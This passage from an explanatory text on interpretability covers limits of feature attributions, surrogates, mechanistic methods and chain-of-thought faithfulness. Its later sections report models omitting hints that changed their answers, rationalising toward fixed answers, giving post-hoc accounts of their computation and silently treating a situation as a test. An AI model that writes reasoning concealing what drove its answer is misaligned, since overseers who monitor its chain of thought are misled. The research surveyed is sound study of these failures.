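| Right, among questions answered | 24% | 46% |
| Points per 100 questions if a mistake costs one | −51 | −4 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

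Other tests use questions that nobody can answer as written, because a detail is missing, the premise is false or the answer is unknown. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions in *AbstentionBench*. Larger models were little better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning, which usually raises accuracy on hard problems, made models 24% worse at declining on average. Such tests must also include answerable questions, because otherwise a model that declined every question would get full marks.

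## Does an explanation of a prediction show what the model relied on?

An explanation of a prediction doesn't necessarily show what the model relied on. Common explanation methods can assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use, or produce the same explanation for two models that respond to a feature in opposite ways. Test accuracy can't reveal either error, because it only measures how often predictions match labels.

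Suppose the invented hospital's software gives a patient a 45% risk of return and lists three earlier admissions as the main reason. The number is accurate if about 45% of such patients return. The explanation is *faithful* if the model's output depended mainly on the earlier admissions. Both can be true even if earlier admissions don't cause patients to return. For example, a faithful explanation of the bill-only model would list the bill as the reason, even though a higher bill didn't make any patient ill.

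### Dividing the credit between features

A *feature attribution* gives each feature a share of the credit for one prediction. One of the most widely used methods, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players, the *Shapley value*. Write $v(S)$ for the model's average output when the features in the set $S$ have this patient's values and the others come from a *baseline*, usually the training data. With $p$ features in all, feature $j$ receives

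$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\left[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right]$$

In words, the method adds the features one at a time, notes how much the output changes when feature $j$ joins, and averages this change over every possible order. Take a model with two features:

| Features set to this patient's values | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Earlier admissions | 25% |
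| Length of stay | 20% |
| Both | 45% |

Earlier admissions raise the risk by 10 points when added first and by 25 points when added second, so they receive the average, 17.5 points. Length of stay receives the average of 5 and 20, or 12.5 points. Together these add up to the 30-point difference between the average patient and this one. Half of that difference comes from the combination of the two features, and the method splits that half equally between them. A model in which earlier admissions always add 17.5 points and a long stay always adds 12.5 would get the same attribution, although it has no combined effect.

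The result also depends on how the method fills in the features outside $S$. The nights-only model adds two percentage points of risk per night. Suppose the average patient stays five nights and this one stayed ten, so the risk is 20% instead of 10%. If the method draws the missing features independently of the known ones, it assigns all 10 points to nights and none to the bill. If it draws them only from patients who match on the known features, it assigns 5 points to each, because the number of nights can be worked out from the bill. Half the credit then goes to a feature the model does not use. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers that found this fault in drawing from matching patients. Drawing independently avoids the fault but requires running the model on impossible patients, such as one with ten nights and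 a five-night bill.

### Gradients and surrogates

For images, researchers often use the *gradient*, which measures how fast the output changes when one pixel changes slightly, and display it as a heat map. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes to an input. If a model adds 5 points of risk for each earlier admission up to the third and nothing after that, the gradient with respect to admissions is zero for a patient with five, even though those admissions added 15 points.

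*Integrated Gradients* instead follows a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Between zero admissions and five, the gradient is 5 for the first three fifths of the way and 0 for the rest. It averages 3 points per admission, so five admissions add 15 points. The gradient of 0 at five admissions is also correct, because a sixth would not change this patient's predicted risk. The 15 points measure the effect of having five admissions rather than none, so they do not imply that one admission fewer would have lowered the risk.

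A *surrogate* is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Developers train it on the complicated model's predictions instead of the true labels, then take the explanation from the surrogate. The method LIME fits a surrogate around one input. It alters that input many times and finds a linear formula that roughly reproduces the complicated model's predictions for the altered versions. A global surrogate uses a single formula for the whole population.

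### One attribution for opposite models

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have two properties that make them seem trustworthy. They are *complete*, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction on the baseline $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

They are also *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of model, no method with both properties is guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting how the output responds when a feature changes.

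For example, suppose two models predict risk from blood pressure alone. Both predict 20% for a patient with a pressure of 120, and both average 15% over the training data. Around 120, the predicted risk rises with blood pressure in one model and falls in the other. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the prediction minus the average, which is 5 points in both models. A doctor who reads "blood pressure: +5" therefore can't tell whether a lower pressure would reduce the predicted risk. If both models predicted 15% for this patient, the attribution would be zero, however steeply the predicted risk changed around 120.

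The general theorem has these conditions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the patient's own value.
- The baseline includes some values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviours in question with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

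Suppose a user has some rule for telling two local behaviours apart, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Let the specificity be the rule's chance of recognising the first behaviour and the sensitivity its chance of recognising the second, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip reaches 50% on both, and no rule can do better on one without doing worse on the other. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the patient, then adjusts their outputs far away so that the attributions are equal.

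The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish that SHAP fails on any given network. On linear models, most such methods give the right answer. But they can also fail on models that aren't contrived. Bilodeau and colleagues consider simple curves such as $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take $x = 1$ and a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.75. The curve rises at $x = 1$ if $a$ is above 0.5, but the attribution is $0.25a - 1$, which is positive only if $a$ is above 4. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign for 31% of the curves.

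They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. To find the right answers, they changed one feature at a time and ran the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at predicting whether the output was sensitive to the feature. This was also true for networks that classified 99% of handwritten digits correctly. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image test treated each pixel as a feature, so it is weaker evidence about how well these methods serve people who look at whole highlighted regions.

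Researchers do draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unjustified. In a 2021 study of cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to judge which rules for admitting patients mattered, and concluded that rules with values near zero had no effect on survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a value near zero doesn't imply that a rule had no effect.

One recommended approach is to decide exactly what one wants to know about the model and then run it on altered inputs. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change as the inputs change, enough runs will give a reliable answer. In one example, about 20,000 runs detect with over 90% sensitivity whether changing ten features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

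### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance what a large network relies on, so researchers test explanations in cases where they can predict how a faithful one would behave. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. This erased everything the network had learned, so a map of what it relied on should have changed. Plain gradient maps did change, but those from some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, stayed much the same. Passing this test doesn't show that a map is correct, because a map can change and still be wrong.

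In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues tested explanation methods by deleting from every image the pixels that a method ranked as most important, training a new network on the altered images, and measuring how far accuracy fell. They retrained because a network that has never seen images with missing pixels may fail on them for that reason alone. For many popular methods, accuracy fell no more than when they deleted pixels at random.

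But retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. Suppose a faithful explanation of the nights-only model attributes its predictions entirely to the number of nights. If the hospital deletes that feature and retrains, the new model uses the bill and is just as accurate, so the explanation seems wrong even though it is faithful. The test measures whether the deleted features held information that the others lacked, which is not quite the same as whether the original model used them.

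Researchers can also plant a feature and control whether it helps to predict the label. They then know which networks could improve their predictions by learning it.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In a well-known success for attribution, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes credit for the output back through a network one layer at a time. The resulting map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly on pictures of horses, so the method seemed to have exposed a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

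They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, a translucent watermark covered the same part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it was on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. For each version, they trained 25 networks, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights, and tested them on all three kinds of picture:

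| Watermarks in training | AUROC, mostly on dogs | AUROC, on half of each | AUROC, no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| On half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

Every group had an AUROC above 0.88 on its own kind of test picture. The networks that used the watermark as a clue scored highest on theirs, but lost 13 points when that clue no longer worked. The networks trained with uninformative watermarks scored about the same on every kind of test picture. A method that shows what a network relies on should therefore give very different results for these two groups.

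Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based form of SHAP and two versions of LRP. They divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area by the average importance of a pixel in the whole picture, so a value of 1 means the area was no more important than average. The value was around 1 on pictures without a watermark. It was around 2 on the same pictures with a watermark, regardless of how they had trained the network.

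Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45–67% of the variation in this value. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue or an uninformative mark in training explained only 2–3%. The value was consistently slightly higher for networks that had learned the clue, so the maps contained some information about training, but far too little to tell from a map which kind of network had produced it. The highest values came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

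The maps looked much like the output of a plain edge filter, which marks abrupt changes in brightness and uses no network. The filter and the raw brightness of the pixels also gave more weight to the watermarked area when the watermark was there.

To separate these influences, the team reversed the pixel coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks did equally well. But the gradient-based form of SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the bright watermark was present. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three groups, probably because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from a baseline, often zero, so pixels with higher values tend to be rated as more important. The other version of LRP and deconvolution still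 highlighted the watermark, as the edge filter did.

High importance in the second group is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network may have a good reason to use a watermark that carries no information about the animal. If a watermark brightens a dog's ear, subtracting the watermark helps the network recognise the ear. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a *suppressor*, and a faithful explanation would have to mark it as important. Someone looking for shortcuts would misread that explanation, but it would not necessarily be wrong about what the network used. The reversed coding and the resemblance to the edge filter are better evidence that the maps mostly reflect the picture.

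A second experiment, on the brightness of 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, gave similar results for every method except deconvolution. Both experiments used one common type of network and the methods' default settings, so other combinations of network and settings may do better.

Despite these findings, the watermark in the horse pictures may really have been a shortcut, as reported in 2019, but the map alone was poor evidence for it. In the chest X-ray study, the researchers also swapped the highlighted letters between images and measured the change in the output. Clark and colleagues warn that planted features can make attribution methods seem better than they are. If researchers insert an artificial lesion that stands out from its surroundings, a method that highlights anything conspicuous will pass the test.

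### When a surrogate imitates the network

Developers judge a surrogate by its *fidelity*, or how closely its predictions match the network's. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured this for linear surrogates as

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right]}{\text{Var}(f(x))}$$

where $f$ is the network and $g$ the surrogate. A value of 1 means that they always agree. The true outcome doesn't appear in the formula, so fidelity can't show whether the surrogate has captured what makes the network accurate.

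On records of medical insurance costs, the network's predictions had an R-squared of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary linear model trained on the actual costs. A linear surrogate, trained to imitate the network, had a fidelity of 0.92 to it but an R-squared of 0.67 for the actual costs. The surrogate predicted costs less accurately than the ordinary linear model, so it captured none of the network's advantage over that model.

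For house prices in California, Eshbaugh trained a network and its surrogate on areas in the middle 80% of incomes, then tested both on the lowest and highest 10% too. The errors are root mean squared errors:

| Income | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

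Fidelity was nearly the same for middle and high incomes, but the surrogate was clearly worse than the network for middle incomes and slightly better for high incomes. The network's error at high incomes had a spread of 0.07, so the surrogate's 0.09 lead is not large. A fidelity of 0.65 also leaves about a third of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained, which is a lot for a model meant to explain them. The insurance result is a clearer demonstration because fidelity was high.

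An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still not be faithful. As long as the hospital charges 1,000 dollars a night, a surrogate that uses only the bill agrees with the nights-only model on every patient. Its fidelity is 1, but the explanation is wrong about which feature the model uses. To expose the mistake, someone would have to change the bill without changing the number of nights, then run both models.

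### Looking inside the network

*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain a network by the steps it carries out internally. Researchers record the network's *activations*, the numbers that its units compute for a given input, and try to work out what they represent and how they produce the output. Some study individual units, or *neurons*. Others train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second model that rewrites the activations $h$ as a combination of learned directions:

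$$\hat{h} = Wz + b$$

The columns of $W$ are the directions, $b$ is a constant, and the entries of $z$ measure how strongly each direction is present. Most entries of $z$ are zero for any one input, so a person has only a few directions to interpret.

An account of this kind predicts what should happen if someone interferes with the network. If a direction represents Paris, removing it should disrupt answers about Paris but not answers about cooking. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested ideas about neurons in language models by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two unrelated facts, the name of a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and the name of a Gospel's author. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention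 "John", so knowing when a part of the network is active is not enough to know what it contributes.

Switching off one part of a model can also have little effect even when that part is involved. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Other neurons may carry the same fact, just as a model could use the bill in place of the number of nights.

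Such accounts are also accurate only for some kinds of input, so, like test scores, they need checking again when conditions change. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, found that when the inputs change, for example to another language, the network's activity moves into directions that the sparse autoencoder didn't learn. In a simplified case, all the activity on familiar text lies along one line, and on new text that line turns by an angle $\theta$. The old direction then misses $\sin^2\theta$ of the activity's squared size, which is 25% at 30 degrees and 75% at 60 degrees. Lim and colleagues realign the learned directions with the new activity, which requires examples of the new text but no labels. In their experiments, this worked at least as well as retraining the autoencoder, judged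 by the effect of removing parts.

More than one account can fit the same network. Suppose two neurons have activations $a$ and $b$, and the output is $3a + b$. We could also describe the network using the sum $s = a + b$ and the difference $d = a - b$, which makes the output $2s + d$. Both descriptions are exactly right, and both predict the same output after any intervention. For example, switching off the first neuron leaves an output of $b$ in the first description. In the second, it makes $s = b$ and $d = -b$, so the output is $2b - b = b$. An experiment on this part of the network can rule out a false account but can't distinguish between these two. A researcher might prefer the one whose parts are easier to recognise, or the one that stays simple when it includes the rest of the network.

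Researchers disagree about which parts of a network to use in an explanation. Many turned to learned directions because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They usually explained this by *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that researchers misread the classic evidence, which came from an image classifier called InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% were. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis. A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that neurons can be described briefly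 and that their activity is predictable. Shone and Dunlap's results also support this view. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Even when a model's parts are readable, someone still has to work out how they combine before the explanation is complete. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand fully how networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that complete accounts had proved difficult and that the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had described their team's similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

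One of the newer tools describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences, without attempting a full account. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations. The reward is higher the closer the reconstructed activations are to the originals. Nothing in the training explicitly rewards a faithful description, so a sentence could help the second model even if it doesn't mean what a human reader would take it to mean. The team therefore checked its main findings with other methods. One finding, from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, was that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without writing this anywhere. Lindsey doesn't consider such tools reliable enough yet to be a main line of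 defence.

### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin argue that even if these difficulties were solved, having both an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it would not explain the phenomenon, no matter how good each became. Accuracy concerns only outcomes, and faithfulness adds only a match between the explanation and the model, so the two together give no information about how the phenomenon works.

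The chest X-ray networks relied on letters that predicted COVID-19 only in certain datasets, and testing at other hospitals exposed this. A network might instead rely on how patients are positioned for the X-ray. If ill patients are positioned differently from healthy ones at every hospital that researchers can test, the network will pass every test. A patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy person would reveal what the network uses, but the records contain no such patient. Researchers would have to create the case by altering an image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. To do either, they must already suspect that positioning matters and know something about X-rays that they can't learn from the network's scores.

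In the last case, the model is right about every possible input. For example, a machine might add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time. One model does the same, and another calculates $n(n+1)/2$. Both always give the machine's answer, and a faithful explanation of each reports its steps, but only the explanation of the first model also describes the machine. A scientist who had the first model and concluded that the machine works the same way would be right. But she would have had the same evidence for a false conclusion if she had been given the second model, so her evidence doesn't justify her belief. The networks that predicted orbits by fitting ellipses rather than computing forces are a less clear-cut example.

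One reply is to build known causes into the model, so that it has to work as the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin accept that this can help, for instance by preventing a network from using positioning in place of disease. But the knowledge of those causes then comes from the model's designer. The design may also fix which parts influence which without determining how the model carries out each step.

A more modest reply is that explanations can supply hypotheses. Oh and Jin accept this, and describe it as learning how a phenomenon might work rather than how it does. They add that even a hypothesis worth pursuing needs some support from outside the model, because otherwise the feature could be a quirk of the training data.

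Suppose a faithful explanation shows that the invented hospital's model relies on whether a patient went home on a Friday. These patients may return more often because they can't get their medicines over the weekend, or because doctors send sicker patients home on Fridays to free up beds. The model would be equally accurate either way. To test the first hypothesis, the hospital could pick half of its Friday patients at random and give them their weekend medicines before they leave. With 1,000 patients in each group, a return rate of 13% with the medicines and 18% without them would be too large a difference to put down to chance, and the second hypothesis wouldn't predict it. If the rates were equal, the hospital would have good reason to doubt that a lack of medicines was the main cause, even though the model was accurate and the explanation faithful.

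## Do a language model's written reasons show how it reached its answer?

A language model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, sometimes shows how it reached the answer and sometimes leaves out what decided it. The answer can be correct in either case. Because the reasoning is in plain words, people easily take it for an account of the computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that use chains of thought. It classified 217 of them as relying on the text to reflect what a model computed. Among medical papers, where the team added further checks, the count was 14 of 35.

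A language model writes one token at a time and computes each token from the question and everything written so far, so its answer can depend on the written steps, on the question directly, or on both. Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12 cm. It writes out Pythagoras's theorem, gets 13 cm for the third side and answers 30 cm. It may have used the written calculation to get 13, or it may have learned in training that 5, 12 and 13 go together. A test that scores only the answer gives full marks either way. Barez and colleagues also describe cases where a model writes that the third side is 16 but then adds 13 to the other two, so the 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written calculation.

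### Adding a hint

The most common test plants an influence and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Choose a wrong option at random, say D, and ask again with a hint, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
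3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to D.
4. Check whether the chain of thought gives the hint as a reason.

If the model's written reasons leave out the hint, the model fails the test, and readers can't learn from those reasons that the answer would have been B without the hint. A pass shows only that the model reported this one influence. The other steps it wrote may have played no part in producing the answer, and it may have left out influences that nobody planted.

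In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 examples in which the right option always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, the models then often picked that letter on new questions, which cut their accuracy by up to 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their choices but never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on *reasoning models*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Other experiments found higher rates for R1, including one by Chua and Evans in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025):

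| Experiment on DeepSeek-R1 | Hint mentioned when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, with a language model as judge | 75% |
| Young, with a keyword search first | 95% |

Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, R1 may have changed in the meantime, and the two experiments defined a mention differently. The definition makes a large difference. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the keyword method counted a mention in 97% of cases across the 12 models, and the judge in 54%. The keyword search accepts any reference to the professor, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on him. In a companion paper on the same 10,276 chains, Young (2026) concludes that faithfulness in this sense is not an objective property of a model. Rates from different experiments are therefore hard to compare, though all of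 these experiments found cases where the reasoning left out the hint. By the judge's count, the rate of mentions ranged from 40% to 90% across the 12 models and had almost no relation to model size.

The result also depends on whether people read the model's reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 hint-driven answers from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Some companies show users only a summary of their models' reasoning, so outsiders can't run the test on the full text.

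These hints are more obvious than those a model encounters when it works with someone's files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on subtler hints. In one scenario, the model received a question about a county vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of a person's politics. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool.

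Among answers that followed the person's preference, the team measured how often the written reasoning included a decision to follow it. In all 15 models, this decision appeared less often when the model had to infer the preference, and less often when the evidence came through a tool rather than in a message. The gap between tool and message ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. Some answers may have matched the preference for other reasons, so the reasoning didn't necessarily leave something out whenever it lacked such a statement.

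### Cutting or altering the reasoning

Another test changes the chain of thought but not the question. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, reworded them, inserted mistakes into them or replaced them with meaningless filler, then had the model answer from the altered text. The model passes if its answer changes, because the answer depended on the text. If the answer stays the same, the altered part apparently wasn't needed. How much the answers depended on the text varied greatly from task to task.

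Deleting a step from a model's written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes does not conclusively show whether the model used that step. Suppose the reasoning for the square root of 144 includes the step "144 = 12 × 12". Deleting the step leaves the answer at 12, because the model can also recall the answer directly. The model may still have used the step in the original run, since it can use both the step and its recall even when either would be enough.

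A changed answer can also mislead, because an altered chain may be unlike anything the model would write itself, and the model may make a mistake for that reason alone. Barez and colleagues also cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing filler such as dots. Some of the benefit of a chain may therefore come from the extra computation rather than the content of the steps.

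Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, combine the two tests to measure how much of a hint's influence passes through the text. Write $x$ for the question, $x_h$ for the question with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ for the chains the model writes in each case, and $p$ for the probability of the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)]$$

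Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 5% without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 35%, so the hint's direct effect is 30 percentage points. Leaving the hint out but using the reasoning the model wrote with it raises the probability from 5% to 45%, so the indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 40 points.

In three small models, the professor hint had a clear indirect effect on the answer through the chain of thought, even when the chain never mentioned the hint. The written reasoning therefore influenced the answer and was not just added after the answer was settled. It could still mislead a reader, because the hint may have led the model to write a one-sided argument that then changed its answer. The reader would see the argument without learning that the hint prompted it.

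### Comparing the text with internal activity

Researchers can also compare the written steps with what happens inside the network. Barez and colleagues describe two cases from a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a learned shortcut for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digits and carrying. This was an explanation given afterwards, not a chain of thought. In the second case, a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. The written derivation led step by step to 4, but the internal activity indicated that the model had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value, 0.8, that would produce 4.

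Researchers can test whether a model used a stated step by finding internal activity that corresponds to the step and checking whether changing that activity changes the answer. If it does, that is strong evidence that the model used the step, though other processes may also have contributed to the answer. Failing to find such activity is weaker evidence that the model didn't use the step, because the methods are incomplete and the most detailed ones are hard to apply to large models.

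*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole chain of reasoning, and probes applied after the reasoning predicted it better. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the internal activity at each token into words and train a classifier to find where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. A classifier like this needs examples labelled faithful or unfaithful, so its test score is only as reliable as those labels.

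### Detectors trained on the wrong target

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined what detectors of unfaithful reasoning learn. They used FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains from four language models that human annotators had labelled:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

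About 69% of the unfaithful reasoning chains end in a wrong answer. A rule that calls a chain unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong therefore has an AUROC of about 0.70 without using the reasoning. The rule is useless in practice because it requires knowing the right answers, but none of the automatic metrics in the comparison beat it. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the chains, reached 0.78.

Splitting the chains by whether the answer was right removes the advantage of spotting wrong answers:

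| AUROC for detecting unfaithful chains | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best automatic metrics | 0.63–0.67 | Not detectably better than guessing |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The metrics failed in cases where the models were wrong, which also contained most of the unfaithful chains. The margins of error do not rule out a small effect. The judge got worse but didn't fail completely.

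One metric even pointed the wrong way. It deletes each of a chain's $T$ steps in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer $a$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|P(a \mid \text{chain}) - P(a \mid \text{chain without step } i)\right|$$

The score is the average drop in the probability of the model's answer when each step of its reasoning is deleted in turn. If the probability starts at 90% and deleting each of three steps leaves it at 60%, 90% and 30%, the score is (0.3 + 0 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3. A higher score should indicate a more faithful chain, but the metric's AUROC was 0.35, so unfaithful chains usually scored higher than faithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve the problem fills in the missing step, while a model arguing towards a fixed answer depends on every step. If they are right, a high score can be a sign of rationalisation.

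Human labels are scarce, so researchers also create unfaithful chains. Angdembay and colleagues did this in two ways. In one, they gave a model the right answer and told it to write a justification. In the other, they collected cases in which a hint turned a wrong answer into the right one and the reasoning didn't mention the hint. They then trained probes to distinguish each kind from chains in which the model had solved the problem without help. The requested justifications were easier to classify, and the probes detected them in all seven models tested.

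The next step was to apply the probes to the human-labelled chains. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC across the network's layers was:

| Probe trained on | Labelled chains, wrong answers | Labelled chains, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications written on instruction | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Answers changed by a hint | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Only the score of 0.62 was clearly better than guessing. The hint result is fragile. In a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, probes trained on hinted mathematics problems didn't transfer, but those trained on hinted logic questions did. Probes trained on instructed justifications didn't transfer clearly in either model.

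The probe's high held-out score correctly estimated how well it recognises justifications written on instruction. Those justifications were an invalid proxy for reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. The score couldn't be used to detect this problem because the test chains were written under the same instruction as the training chains.

The human labels are also a proxy, because annotators read the text and can't see the computation. They may also have known which answers were wrong, which could account for part of the 69%. Angdembay and colleagues reply that the metric that was backwards on the human labels was also backwards on the hinted chains, whose labels don't depend on any annotator. They concede that the 69% figure applies only to this collection.

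### Is an incomplete reason a false one?

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test counts an incomplete explanation as a wrong one. A network does many things in parallel, and no readable text could list them all. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains failed. But when they replaced failed chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. In those cases the model had used the chain, even though the chain didn't mention the hint.

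They also had each model write 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this chance rose to close to 90% at $k = 16$. They take this rise as a sign that the hint is part of the model's reasoning but that a single chain often has no room to mention it.

The rise alone is weak evidence, because any mention rate above zero produces one. If 10% of chains mention the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 independent chains does is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%, but a user who sees one chain has a 90% chance of seeing no mention of it. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the curves for two other kinds of hint stayed nearly flat, but a mention rate near zero would also produce nearly flat curves. Their automatic judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it detected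 only 31% of the real ones. The results from replacing the chains still held when the team kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

Barez and colleagues agree that a faithful chain doesn't have to describe every internal computation, but they require it to include every factor critical to the answer, and a hint that changed the answer is one. The disagreement is partly about what the reader wants to know. Someone checking a proof needs the stated steps to be sound and may not care what prompted them, but someone checking whether a lending model used an applicant's sex needs to know what would have changed the decision. For that purpose, an omission does as much harm as a false statement.

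### Reasoning the model can't skip

Most hints in these tests, such as "the answer is D", are simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether the written reasoning becomes more informative when the model has to work to understand the hint.

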